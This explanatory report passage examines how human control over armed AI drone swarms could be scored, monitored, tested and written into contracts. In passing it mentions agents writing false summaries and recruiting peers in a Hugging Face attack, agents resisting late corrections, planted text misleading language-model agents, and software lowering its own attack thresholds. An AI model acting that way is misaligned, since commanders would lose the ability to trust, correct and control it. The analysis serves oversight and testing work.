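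The collective budget can be stricter than the individual budgets combined. In the scenario it is 25, while the eight individual budgets add up to 40. If every drone used 1.25, a quarter of its own budget, the swarm would have used 10, or 40% of the collective budget. The score would be 0.75 using the individual budgets but 0.60 using the collective one, so designers have to decide which to use.

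Combat losses have a similar effect if destroyed drones count as unresponsive. A swarm of eight that loses four has a coherence score of 0.5 and may take only reversible actions, even if the other four follow every order. After a fifth loss, the score is 0.375 and all offensive actions stop. But a single armed drone that doesn't follow its orders leaves the score at 0.875, which allows normal operations. In a swarm of 100, it would leave the score at 0.99.

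An operator often can't tell whether a silent drone has crashed or is still flying with a warhead. This makes it hard to measure control by counting only surviving drones, though doing so would keep combat losses from distorting the result. It might be better to report the share of drones still in contact and, separately, raise an immediate alarm for any armed drone that may be flying out of control.

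### Who supplies the numbers

The minimum is easy to calculate, but several of its inputs are hard to measure. Before deployment, a panel of operators can write down what each test order means, and evaluators can compare the agent's behaviour with those meanings. In flight, nobody has time to do this for a new order. Yet the interpretation score changes during Sahoo's scenario, which requires some way to measure the agent's interpretation during the mission.

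Software that compares texts is one candidate for measuring human control, but a common kind is unreliable for this purpose. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how similar the two lists are. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports that this method let through all 56 changes that altered the meaning of an instruction. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96. The method did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities, which would matter in an order such as "you must stay 300 metres from the clinic".

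Frias tested one working system on small sets of text. Some other embedding models were better at telling a reversal from a paraphrase, but the best of them did no better than chance on new text when Frias put it into the check. The problem affects more than one model. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a sentence about research grants whose similarity to a near-copy was 0.96, and 0.98 after negation. A military system that used such a measure might treat "hold fire" and "open fire" as almost identical.

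Even with perfect measurements, the interpretation score can also hide a serious error because it is an average. An agent that interprets 19 of 20 orders exactly and completely misreads the other scores 0.95, the same as Sahoo's drones at the start of the mission. The misread order could be the one to stop firing. The minimum rule prevents high scores on other components from masking a low one, but it doesn't catch a single serious error averaged into a high component score.

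Corrections are easier to measure when they involve distances or sensor time, but even then the ratio compares only the size of two changes. A drone told to move 500 metres north that instead moves 500 metres south would receive a perfect score unless the measure also included direction. An order such as "treat that building as a school from now on" may produce no visible change to measure until the drone has a reason to attack the building.

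The belief score needs a number from the agent and another from the operator, but agents' numbers are often inaccurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to estimate the chance that proposed fixes to 100 software problems would work. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of the fixes worked. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were also overconfident. Asking the agents to look for faults reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

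*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' stated confidence can help to rank cases but should not be treated as a probability without recalibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training that rewarded agents for confidence that matched their results made them better at recognising early which tasks they would fail. The clear gains came in two simulated text environments, which are very different from a drone's task of identifying a missile launcher in a wood.

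Operators would also have to supply numbers, and few people naturally think that a wood is "35% likely" to hide a launcher. Answering ten such questions every five minutes, at five seconds each, would take up a sixth of an operator's time. A busy operator might copy the drone's figure instead. Suppose a drone gives 77% when the true chance is 22%. An operator who correctly says 22% creates a gap of 0.55 and a score of 0.45, which restricts the swarm, while one who copies the 77% gets a perfect score. The score measures only whether the operator and the drone agree, so automation bias would make control look better.

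Freshness can also mislead, because an operator who presses "confirm" without reading still resets the clock. If each drone's summary takes a minute to read and is due every 15 minutes, eight drones take up more than half of the operator's time, and 25 drones would need 25 minutes of reading in each 15-minute period, which is more than one operator can do. Sahoo suggests that other AI systems could do the routine monitoring, but somebody would then have to check those systems. An agent can also write a false summary, as some did in the records METR examined after the Hugging Face attack.

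### What counts as irreversible

Judging how hard an action is to undo is difficult even for ordinary office software. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 software tools that AI agents can use into five classes, from actions with nothing to undo to irreversible ones. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI assistant and rated 148. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft list, while 67 were more severe and six less severe. Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed, so this was not an independent test of agreement. But the ratings differed over questions that would also arise in a war, such as whether it matters that outsiders saw the action and who has the power to reverse it.

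Waghmare and Sufi call an action exactly reversible only if somebody recorded the earlier state, the person responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By that standard, very little that a drone does near an enemy is reversible. A drone that flies over a village can fly back, but the enemy may have seen it, and switching on its radar can reveal its position. Restoring the old state can also do new damage. In their experiments, restoring a saved file erased edits that somebody else had made in the meantime. Similarly, a drone that returns to its old position may leave a gap in a plan that other drones have since built around its new one.

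For software agents, *POLAR* (2026) instead measures a proposed action's reversibility by searching for a sequence of actions that would undo it. Actions with side effects outside the system score zero. The method avoids much of the argument over classes, but nearly every action that matters on a battlefield would score zero.

Adding up the amounts deducted for each step can also understate the risk of a sequence. In the earlier example of a drone that passes a target to artillery in four permitted steps, the steps might deduct 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 from a budget of 5. The total, 0.55, is 11% of the budget, so the score is still 0.89 and the mission counts as normal, although the guns may be about to fire. The budget is supposed to catch such a sequence, but it can do so only if the deduction for sending coordinates accounts for what the recipient is likely to do with them.

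### Uncalibrated scores and enemy interference

Nobody has calibrated the six scores or tested them in the field, and Sahoo lists the lack of calibration among the framework's main limitations. The formulas put minutes, drone counts and probabilities on the same 0-to-1 scale, but a freshness score of 0.6 and a coherence score of 0.6 might represent very different risks.

The limits designers choose can therefore determine which component is lowest. Suppose checkpoints are 15 minutes apart. If the maximum time in the freshness formula is 30 minutes, the swarm loses its freedom to take irreversible actions for the last three minutes before every checkpoint. If the maximum is 75 minutes, freshness alone never restricts it. To choose between these maximums, an army would need to run experiments with operators to measure how quickly their knowledge becomes dangerously outdated.

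An enemy could also try to trigger the restrictions by making a healthy swarm look disobedient, confused or out of contact. This could lower the score, and the swarm's own safeguards would then limit what it could do, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". The proposed defences include keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make the restrictions harder for an enemy to predict, but it would also make them harder to predict for the commander, who needs to know whether the swarm will still be able to act in the next minute.

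It is also unclear where the score should be calculated. Software at the operator's station has the information from the operator's side, but jamming could stop it from sending restrictions to the drones. Software on each drone can act without a link, but it then has no way to get current information about what the operator believes or how many other drones are still responding. A workable design would probably need software in both places, with simple limits stored on each drone for when the link fails.

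### Runtime monitoring in aircraft and cars

Aircraft already carry simple limits of this kind. In runtime monitoring, also called run-time assurance, a simple, well-tested program monitors a more complicated one and takes over when necessary. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, published by the standards organisation ASTM in 2021, describes the main parts. A safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching limits the designers set in advance. If it is, a switch transfers control from the complicated program to a recovery function, such as a climb away from the ground. The complicated program can be a neural network that nobody could certify by ordinary methods, because the safety case depends on the parts around it.

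The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is the best-known example of a system with a backup controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, a manoeuvre that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites as an example of backup control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots. The U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so it is designed to intervene late. Frequent unnecessary takeovers would interfere with combat flying.

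The Boeing 777 uses a related idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex flight controller and a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The method can also work for groups. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) applied it to teams of robots and groups of F-16s. They proved that their checks prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks didn't require knowledge of how the networks worked, which is useful for an army that buys language-model agents it can't inspect.

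These monitors succeed because the danger is measurable and there is a reliable way to avoid it. A computer can calculate how much height an F-16 needs to pull up, and pulling up is almost always better than hitting the ground. Sahoo's score has to measure meaning and belief, and its safe state may be dangerous. Returning to base could lead an enemy there, and holding position could leave a drone over a crowd until its battery runs out. A swarm defending a ship could let a missile through if it stopped. Designers would have to choose a different safe state for each mission, and perhaps for each stage.

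Earlier work on monitoring self-driving cars has concentrated on collisions, road limits and whether a manoeuvre is feasible, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's monitor also checks whether a high-level command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor for drones could check whether searching a new area would leave enough battery to return without crossing a forbidden zone. It would not show whether the commander had meant the drones to search there.

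For armed swarms, runtime monitors are best suited to conditions that software can check directly, such as a permitted area, a time limit and a valid authorisation for each weapon release. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Oktenli proposes a similar mechanism outside the AI that would hold each high-stakes action briefly and cancel it if authorisation didn't arrive. Human involvement would depend on the target, so a drone could reposition itself freely but would need a person's approval to attack near protected civilian infrastructure.

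This check can prevent an attack that nobody authorised, and unlike Sahoo's score, it doesn't require an estimate of the overall quality of control. But it can't show whether the person who authorised an attack understood what was happening. Oktenli recognises that checking each action separately can miss a harmful sequence, so the check would also need some record of the sequence as a whole. Sahoo's scores could help there if they were used to warn the commander about a growing disagreement or an outdated picture of the situation, but not to restrict the swarm automatically until tests had shown which values were dangerous.

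## Testing a swarm before it is fielded

A manufacturer could test all 25 drones in a swarm, find no faults in them and still deliver a swarm that fails. The eight drones that ended up circling a barn could each have passed tests of navigation, radio and collision avoidance. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that the international safety standards for robots cover individual robots but not the hazards that arise when robots interact.

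### Why testing each drone is not enough

The number of situations to test grows much faster than the number of drones. Suppose each drone is always doing one of five things: searching, tracking, attacking, returning or flying without contact. Three drones then have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, eight have 390,625, and 25 have about 300 million billion. Checking every combination for 25 drones would take a computer more than 9,000 years at a million per second.

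Many of these combinations are equivalent if the drones are interchangeable and only the number doing each thing matters. In that case 25 drones have 23,751 combinations, which a computer could check in moments. But a swarm's behaviour also depends on where each drone is, which messages it has received and what it has misidentified, so testers can try only a sample of what might happen.

The error rate of a single drone is also a poor guide to that of the swarm. If each drone has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error on a mission, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 25 drones is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. Drones that share software and cameras will tend to make the same errors, though, which changes the result in a way that no test of single drones can reveal. Over 10,000 missions, the two extremes look like this:

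| Errors | Missions with an error | Drones in error on such a mission | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 247 | Usually 1 | About 250 |
| Fully shared | About 10 | All 25 | About 250 |

Each drone has the same 0.1% error rate in both rows. When drones share errors, incidents are rarer, but many drones can make the same mistake at once and kill many people. Shared errors also reduce what testers learn from each flight. Twelve missions by a swarm of 25 add up to 300 drone flights, but if the drones share every mistake, those flights provide only 12 independent trials.

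### How many trials are enough

A trial should be a complete mission by the whole swarm. Suppose a failure means an attack on something outside the approved targets, and an army wants evidence that this happens on fewer than 1% of missions. Completing 100 missions without a failure is weak evidence, because a swarm with a true failure rate of 1% would still have a 37% chance of doing so. It takes 299 missions for that chance to fall below 5%, so the army needs 299 missions without a failure to have 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

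Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 missions without a failure, compared with 299 for a rate below 1%. The number needed is about three divided by the failure rate. At two missions a day, 299 take five months and 2,995 take more than four years. A swarm that flew every day and failed 1% of the time would attack the wrong thing three or four times a year, so the lower standard isn't very reassuring.

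These numbers assume no failures. After one failure, the army would need 473 missions in total to show a failure rate below 1%. A swarm that is good enough can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 missions without a failure.

The arithmetic also holds only if the software stays the same, so strictly the count starts again after every update. Engineers might reasonably make an exception for a new colour on the operator's map, but the effects of other small changes are hard to predict. For example, if drones wait 10 seconds instead of 30 before taking over a silent neighbour's task, duplicate attacks become more likely. Replacing the language model in an agent could change how it interprets any order. With an update every two weeks, testers would need to fly 21 clean missions a day to re-establish the 1% figure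 each time. The buyer would also need a contract that requires the retesting.

Randomly chosen test missions measure how often a swarm fails by chance, so they can understate how often it will fail against an enemy who deliberately causes those failures. Suppose a swarm fails whenever somebody slowly shifts its position signal, and this happens in one test mission in 200. The measured failure rate is 0.5%. An enemy who discovers the weakness can raise the rate to 100% by shifting the signal on every mission, even though the swarm hasn't changed.

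A test reveals little if it leaves out the enemy's methods, as American forces have already seen with the Switchblade attack drone. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, a programme to get drones to the forces quickly, fielded the Switchblade fast by the department's standards. But limited initial testing had left it unprepared for the electronic warfare in Ukraine, where it underperformed, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

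### Simulation and field trials

Simulation is the cheapest way to run thousands of missions. If each takes a minute of computer time, one machine can run 2,995 in about two days. Testers can stop a motor or cut a radio link at any point, and they could easily discover that one mistaken report draws eight drones to a barn. But runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulated world. If every simulated vehicle is either a tank or a lorry, the runs can't show how the swarm would respond to a bus, however many there are.

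Field trials use real radios, weather and batteries, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. U.S. law requires weapons to undergo field tests "under realistic combat conditions", which are hard to create on a range. Heavy jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones, no enemy fires back at the swarm, and testers can't release an armed swarm among real civilians. The printed tags in OFFSET and the inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding were compromises between realism and these limits.

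Simulation and test flights work best together. Testers can use simulation to find the missions most likely to go wrong, fly some of them for real and compare the results. If the simulator predicts that a scattered swarm will regroup in 20 seconds and the real one takes 50, engineers shouldn't rely on any simulated result about regrouping until they know why.

### Formal verification of coordination rules

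Formal verification covers every case instead of a sample. Engineers describe the coordination rules as a mathematical model and prove that the model always has a given property. A program called a model checker can do this by working through every sequence of events the model allows.

Suppose drone B takes over drone A's task after 30 seconds without a message from A, and the designers want to be certain that two drones never have the same task at once. The model checker would soon find a counterexample in which A is behind a hill, out of contact but still working on the task, when B takes over. The designers could add a rule that A drops its task after 20 seconds without a message from B. The checker would then find a subtler case in which B's messages reach A but A's don't reach B, so A keeps the task and B takes it too.

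The solution is for A to drop the task once 20 seconds have passed since it sent the latest message that B has acknowledged. B waits at least 30 seconds after A sent that message before taking the task, so A always gives it up at least ten seconds earlier. This holds whichever messages get lost, as long as the drones' clocks run at the same rate. A field trial would have exposed the one-way fault only if a radio had happened to fail in that direction.

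But the proof covers only the property the designers chose. If A destroys its target and loses contact before it can report the strike, B will attack the same place half a minute later, when rescuers may have arrived. The proof still holds, because no two drones had the task at once. It also can't show that the target was a tank, because the model contains tasks and messages but no camera images.

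Checking every sequence, like testing every combination, becomes impossible as a swarm grows because there are too many. One way around this is to model only how many members are in each state, not which ones. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), a follow-up to AERoS, notes that such models are particularly useful for large swarms and describes earlier work that combined them with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

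A swarm can meet a limit on average and still break it often. One of the sample requirements in AERoS, for a swarm that works in a cloakroom, is that fewer than 10% of the robots should be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. Suppose 20 robots are away from the site, each moving robot has a 1% chance of stopping in any second, and each stationary one has a 10% chance of starting again. In the long run, each robot is stationary 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 9.1% of the time, which is under the limit. But fewer than 10% of 20 robots means at most one, and the chance that two or more are stationary at a given moment is about 55%.

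This calculation treats the robots as independent. If a stationary robot blocks a doorway, others will stop behind it and the true figure will be worse. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* criticises earlier methods on related grounds. Few connect a model of the single robot to a model of the whole swarm, and they don't use simulation data to set the values in the formal model. Without such data, the 1% and 10% in the example would be guesses, but the model checker would still produce a precise answer from them.

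Formal verification is much less useful for swarms of language-model agents, because nobody can write down a compact set of rules that such a model follows. Engineers can still verify the fixed software around the model. They could prove, for instance, that no message from the model can release a weapon without valid authorisation, but not that the model will correctly interpret an order such as "hold the bridge".

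### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, a red team plays the enemy and tries to make the swarm fail. It may jam links, falsify positions, plant text for a language model to read, or take over a member of the swarm. Unlike random trials, this tests the swarm against an opponent who picks the worst conditions. Paul Scharre describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers trained an AI surveillance system on U.S. Marines walking about, and eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, two of them by hiding under a cardboard box.

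For swarms, Sahoo proposes that the buyer deliberately compromise a fraction of the members and check that the rest stay under control. The result depends on which members are compromised as well as how many. There are more than a million ways to pick eight drones out of 25, and the rest of a swarm may stay under control in most of these cases but not when the eight are the ones that connect its two halves. A good red team would look for such critical groups. Sahoo also proposes that the red team attack the safeguards, for example by faking signs of disobedience to make the swarm restrict itself.

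A red team's success proves that a weakness exists, but its failure is much harder to interpret because the team may have been too small, too hurried or unfamiliar with the enemy's latest methods. Buyers should therefore ask how long the team had and what it knew about the design, as well as whether it won. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon hire staff specifically to red-team autonomous systems, including by poisoning their training data and fooling their sensors.

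### Assurance cases for emergent behaviour

None of these methods is enough on its own, so developers of aircraft and other dangerous systems combine the results in an assurance case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AERoS adapts the idea to swarms. Developers identify the hazards the whole swarm could cause, turn them into measurable requirements, and decide what data and test environments they need. They then design, verify and deploy the behaviour, and each stage adds evidence to the case. When a test fails, they go back to an earlier stage.

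The example is a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Abeywickrama and colleagues set requirements for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst acceptable case. Armed drones would need different ones, but the same kinds of limit could apply:

| Cloakroom requirement | Possible counterpart for armed drones |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one high-impact collision in a day without faults | A maximum rate of attacks on unapproved targets |
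| Less than 0.1% more such collisions when 10% of robots lose all communication | Almost no increase in that rate when jamming cuts off 10% of the drones |
| Speed below 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a guest | No weapon release within a set distance of civilians |
| Fewer than five robots asking a trained person for help at once | Fewer than five approval requests waiting for the operator at once |

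The last row is especially useful for human control because it includes the operator's workload in the requirements the swarm must meet, so the army doesn't discover the workload only later. All of these requirements apply to the swarm as a whole, so a developer can't meet them by showing that one robot works.

However, a precise numerical limit can still be impossible to test. If the swarm has about one serious collision a day, an increase of 0.1% means one extra collision in 1,000 days. Over that period, chance alone would commonly move the total up or down by about 30, so no realistic trial could detect the difference. The paper presents these requirements only as samples, but a military buyer who copied the format could easily set a limit that nobody can check.

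AERoS also helps match methods to requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues would use simulation or physical tests to check the effect of a broken wheel, because the physics is too complicated for a formal model. For the limit on stationary robots, they prefer the kind of probability calculation described above.

There is little evidence that the process works. The simulator reproduced a laboratory measuring 4 metres by 4, much smaller than a venue for 10,000 guests. The researchers used it to check every cloakroom requirement except the one that robots should operate only where people carry devices that reveal their position. A battlefield swarm can rarely count on people carrying such devices. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that a gap will remain between testing and everyday use, and they ask developers to log the differences they expect. They also say that they haven't yet worked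 through a complete example and that the process doesn't cover robots that learn. They want testers to be able to shut down the entire swarm in an emergency, but a drone with a warhead and no radio link has no option as safe as stopping is for a cloakroom robot.

### Two tests before purchase

Sahoo describes two tests that a buyer could run on language-model agents before approving them. The tests would provide the initial interpretation and correction scores, but they would also be useful to an army that rejected the rest of the framework.

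In the interpretation test, military operators on a panel first write down typical orders in the words they would really use, including orders to move surveillance, authorise an attack, change the mission or abort it. They also document exactly what they mean by each order. "Hold the bridge", for example, might mean "stay within 500 metres, report any vehicle and do not attack without approval". A red team then prepares misleading situations for each order, using false intelligence reports, falsified sensor data or instructions hidden in text that the agent will read.

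The agent receives every order twice, once in a normal situation and once in a misleading one. Evaluators infer how it understood the order from its actions and, when available, its written reasoning. Its actions are better evidence because an agent can write one thing and do another. The buyer sets the pass mark, and an agent that scores below it isn't approved. Sahoo doesn't suggest a specific mark.

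The difference between an agent's scores in normal and misleading situations is more informative than its overall average. An agent that scores 0.98 in normal situations and 0.78 in misleading ones has a respectable average of 0.88, but that average doesn't show how easily an enemy could mislead the agent. Abort orders also need a separate test. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misreads fewer than 1% of them, testers would have to give it 299 abort orders in varied situations without a single misreading. Because a language model can respond differently to the same words, they would also have to repeat many of the cases.

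The panel could identify ambiguous orders before the agent is involved. If ten operators write down what "secure the crossing" means and three disagree with the rest, the order is ambiguous for people too. Banning the phrase would then be better than blaming the agent for choosing the wrong meaning.

In the correction test, operators issue standard corrections, from small adjustments to complete redirections, during simulated missions. They record the change they want in measurable terms, and evaluators measure the behaviour before and after.

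The 90% pass mark for large corrections has a serious flaw if testers apply it to a swarm as a whole. If an operator orders 25 armed drones to abort and 23 return, the swarm has made 92% of the intended change and passes, even though two armed drones are still heading for the target. Testers should therefore measure each drone separately and count an abort as a success only if the drone aborts completely.

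The timing of corrections also matters. Sahoo warns that an agent could achieve 95% of an intended change in the test before deployment but only 40% after hours of work with contaminated data. The figures are invented, but the concern is reasonable because an agent that has spent hours collecting false evidence has more reasons to keep to its plan. A test that issues its corrections in the first ten minutes wouldn't detect this. Testers would need to run long missions, feed in false evidence gradually and correct the agent near the end, preferably under conditions the agent can't distinguish from a real mission.

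### How DARPA plans to test DICE

DARPA has the most detailed public plan for testing large groups of language-model agents. In DICE, its programme to coordinate up to 100,000 agents without a central planner, one organisation will build the simulator and run the evaluations, and DARPA bars it from developing the coordination software. DARPA's budget guidance is based on a February start, which would put the first contest, against a centrally orchestrated group, in September 2027.

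After that, the development teams' groups of agents compete against each other in months 13, 16, 19 and 23, and the month 23 results determine which teams continue. The final contest, in month 35, uses missions that the developers have not seen. DARPA gives the example of a whole campaign in the style of a strategy game, in which agents acquire raw materials, run factories, organise supplies, fight and assess the damage.

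This plan's unseen missions make it harder for developers to prepare only for the test, and an opposing team can adapt to a group's weaknesses, which a fixed script can't do. But a contest only shows which team is better, so if all the groups share a weakness, one of them will still win.

The final target for role-keeping requires agents to stay in their roles for 10,000 reasoning steps despite misleading information. For an agent to have a 95% chance of doing this, its chance of drifting at any one step must be no more than about 1 in 195,000. Even then, about 5,000 agents in a group of 100,000 would leave their roles before completing the 10,000 steps. DARPA has not set a required percentage and lets the acceptable level depend on the mission.

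Testers will simulate failed, captured or rogue agents by instructing ordinary agents to behave like them. This is easy and lets testers place thousands of faulty agents anywhere in the group. But an agent told to play a traitor behaves as its model predicts a traitor would, while a real attacker would study the coordination software and choose the best moment to lie. Agents that go rogue on their own may also differ from those told to misbehave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited their peers to a project they wanted to pursue, and agents following an instruction might be much less persuasive.

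When DARPA tests whether agents keep to their roles, it limits the attacks to manipulated information. It encourages teams to examine attacks on the control software but doesn't require them to. The simulator doesn't need detailed physics either, so simple probabilities may decide who wins a fight. This simplification is sensible for 100,000 agents, but it leaves out weak radio signals, flat batteries and camera errors, such as identifying a bus as a tank, unless the testers add them.

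DARPA wants to measure how well a group grows, adapts, resists attack and keeps to its mission. The biggest omission from the listed measures is whether an operator understands what the group is doing. A group could win every contest without its commander knowing why. Good results would support DICE as a method of coordination, but an army would still need separate trials with operators, real machines and a live red team before buying an armed version.

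### American testing capacity in 2025 and 2026

Testing takes people, ranges and time, and the United States has cut its independent testing staff just as it tries to buy drones faster. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists testing as one of eight barriers to the military's use of AI. He cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. It can also take years. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after its 2012 contract but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024. Testing didn't cause all of that delay, because development continued alongside it.

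Ukraine, by contrast, can now test and approve an unmanned system in as little as two weeks, down from one to two years. A soldier told Steckler that his side does not worry about bad equipment: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone whose faults are obvious to its pilot, but much less well for a swarm that attacks a bus when nobody is watching, or for a fault that appears once in 300 missions. Steckler accepts field testing by users for cheap, simple drones but wants careful scrutiny of systems that carry out complex operations, and he argues that the Pentagon should expand its testing teams.

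In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons. The office is independent of the military services, which have their own test teams. It had 94 staff, and the order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). That is a cut of 51%. Other accounts give higher figures because they count differently. For example, 30 civilians is 76% fewer than the 126 the office was authorised to employ. Steckler puts the cuts at nearly 74% of staff and 80% of the budget. Hegseth said that the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

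The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of programmes on the testing office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight.

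GAO also found that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track purchasing scheme, the kind that new drone systems may well use. Its remaining staff reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, the most obvious threat to a swarm's communications. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, but set up new units for cyber and space. GAO described a risk but did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

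Judging the tests that do take place has also become harder for outsiders. In August 2026, two members of Congress protested that the office had removed all its public reports from its website and that readers now needed a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is legitimate, since a list of the conditions in which a swarm fails would help an enemy. But it is a better reason to withhold particular details than whole reports, some of which had been public for years.

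Some proposals aim to make testing faster without weakening it. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy. It wanted testers to help plan purchases from the start, and repeated rounds of testing with digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Early involvement would be particularly valuable for swarms, because testers could ask for logs, fault switches and a way to replay missions while engineers can still add them cheaply. Steckler also calls for dedicated ranges where units can routinely fly and crash drones, which most American training areas can't yet support.

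## What a military buyer can require

A tester who finds a fault in a swarm can't make the manufacturer correct it unless the contract says so. An army has the most influence before it signs, while several companies are still competing for the order. After that, every change requires extra money or time, and once the drones are in service, the army may depend on the supplier even to explain what they did.

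### From requirement to update

Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, divide a typical purchase into six phases. An army buying a swarm of 25 armed drones could make demands about control in each of them:

| Phase | What the buyer can still demand |
|---|---|
| Assess the need | A reason for arming the swarm, when an unarmed one might find targets for piloted drones |
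| Specify requirements | Exact limits, such as no attack more than five minutes after an operator approved the target |
| Invite offers | Test results and known failures from every bidder |
| Evaluate and select | Trials of the whole swarm by the buyer's own testers |
| Contract and delivery | Access to logs, notice of updates and the right to refuse payment |
| Review | A retest of each new version, if the contract already provides for it |

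An army can enforce a principle only if the specification turns it into a requirement that can be tested. A company can claim that almost any design keeps people in "meaningful" command, and the buyer would struggle to prove otherwise. But testers can check the five-minute limit against the logs, and a company that breaks it must correct the fault for the army. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. They argue that this could also make purchases faster, since companies would know what to build before they bid.

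With software, the phases overlap and repeat. The army gets another chance to refuse with each new version, but only if it can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the supplier stops supporting the old version after a month, the army has to accept the update or ground its drones.

The buyer also needs data to check proprietary systems and monitor their performance. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute that also campaigns, questions whether the Pentagon can get this data. The study also shows that a large contract doesn't guarantee a working product. In 2018 the U.S. Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned the contract to Anduril.

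Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to determine how governments apply their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up purchases. They drew on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, so their study makes a good case for what a contract could do but provides little evidence that such contracts have worked.

### The terms of Swarm Forge

Swarm Forge is the clearest public example of how the Pentagon states its requirements for a swarm. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the project, published its call on 16 March 2026 and gave companies a month to submit a five-page paper and a one-page chart. CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) required each demonstration to include at least four small drones operating at once, under software that could handle aircraft from several vendors. The drones had to work "in a non-deterministic manner" where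 communications were jammed or unreliable. The missions included reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", which means locating, tracking and attacking a target.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* lists other attributes the office wanted, including decentralised control, AI agents that assign roles, and learning in the field. The drones should need "minimal operator intervention" but remain under "meaningful human command".

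Those last two phrases can fit together. A commander could choose the targets and the area, then let the drones decide which one goes where, much as Pasika's operators do. But the office also asked for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, and a company could take that to mean that the drones find, choose and attack a target nobody has looked at. The call allows either design. Military doctrine would normally settle which decisions a commander must make in person, but the office acknowledges that the United States lacks doctrine for massed robots. DefenseScoop notes that the call doesn't explicitly address how the project will supply it. The companies therefore have considerable freedom to decide what "meaningful human command" means.

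A decentralised swarm keeps operating after jamming cuts its link to the operator, which is why the Pentagon wants one. From then on, the swarm's only human commands are those the operator gave before the link failed. A contract would have to state how long those instructions stay valid, and the published terms set no such limit.

Letting a swarm learn in the field undermines the claim that it has been "validated". According to DefenseScoop, the software should be able to adjust its confidence thresholds and the types of object it recognises during a mission. Suppose a valley contains 10 tanks and 50 civilian lorries. At a threshold of 90%, the drones accept eight tanks and one lorry as targets. At 70%, they accept nine tanks and five lorries. The lower threshold adds one tank and four lorries, which a test at 90% would not have shown. The call also mentions "dynamic operator control" of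 the recognition models, so perhaps a person would make the change. The contract should require a person to make it, because software that lowers its own threshold after missing tanks changes the conditions under which it may attack.

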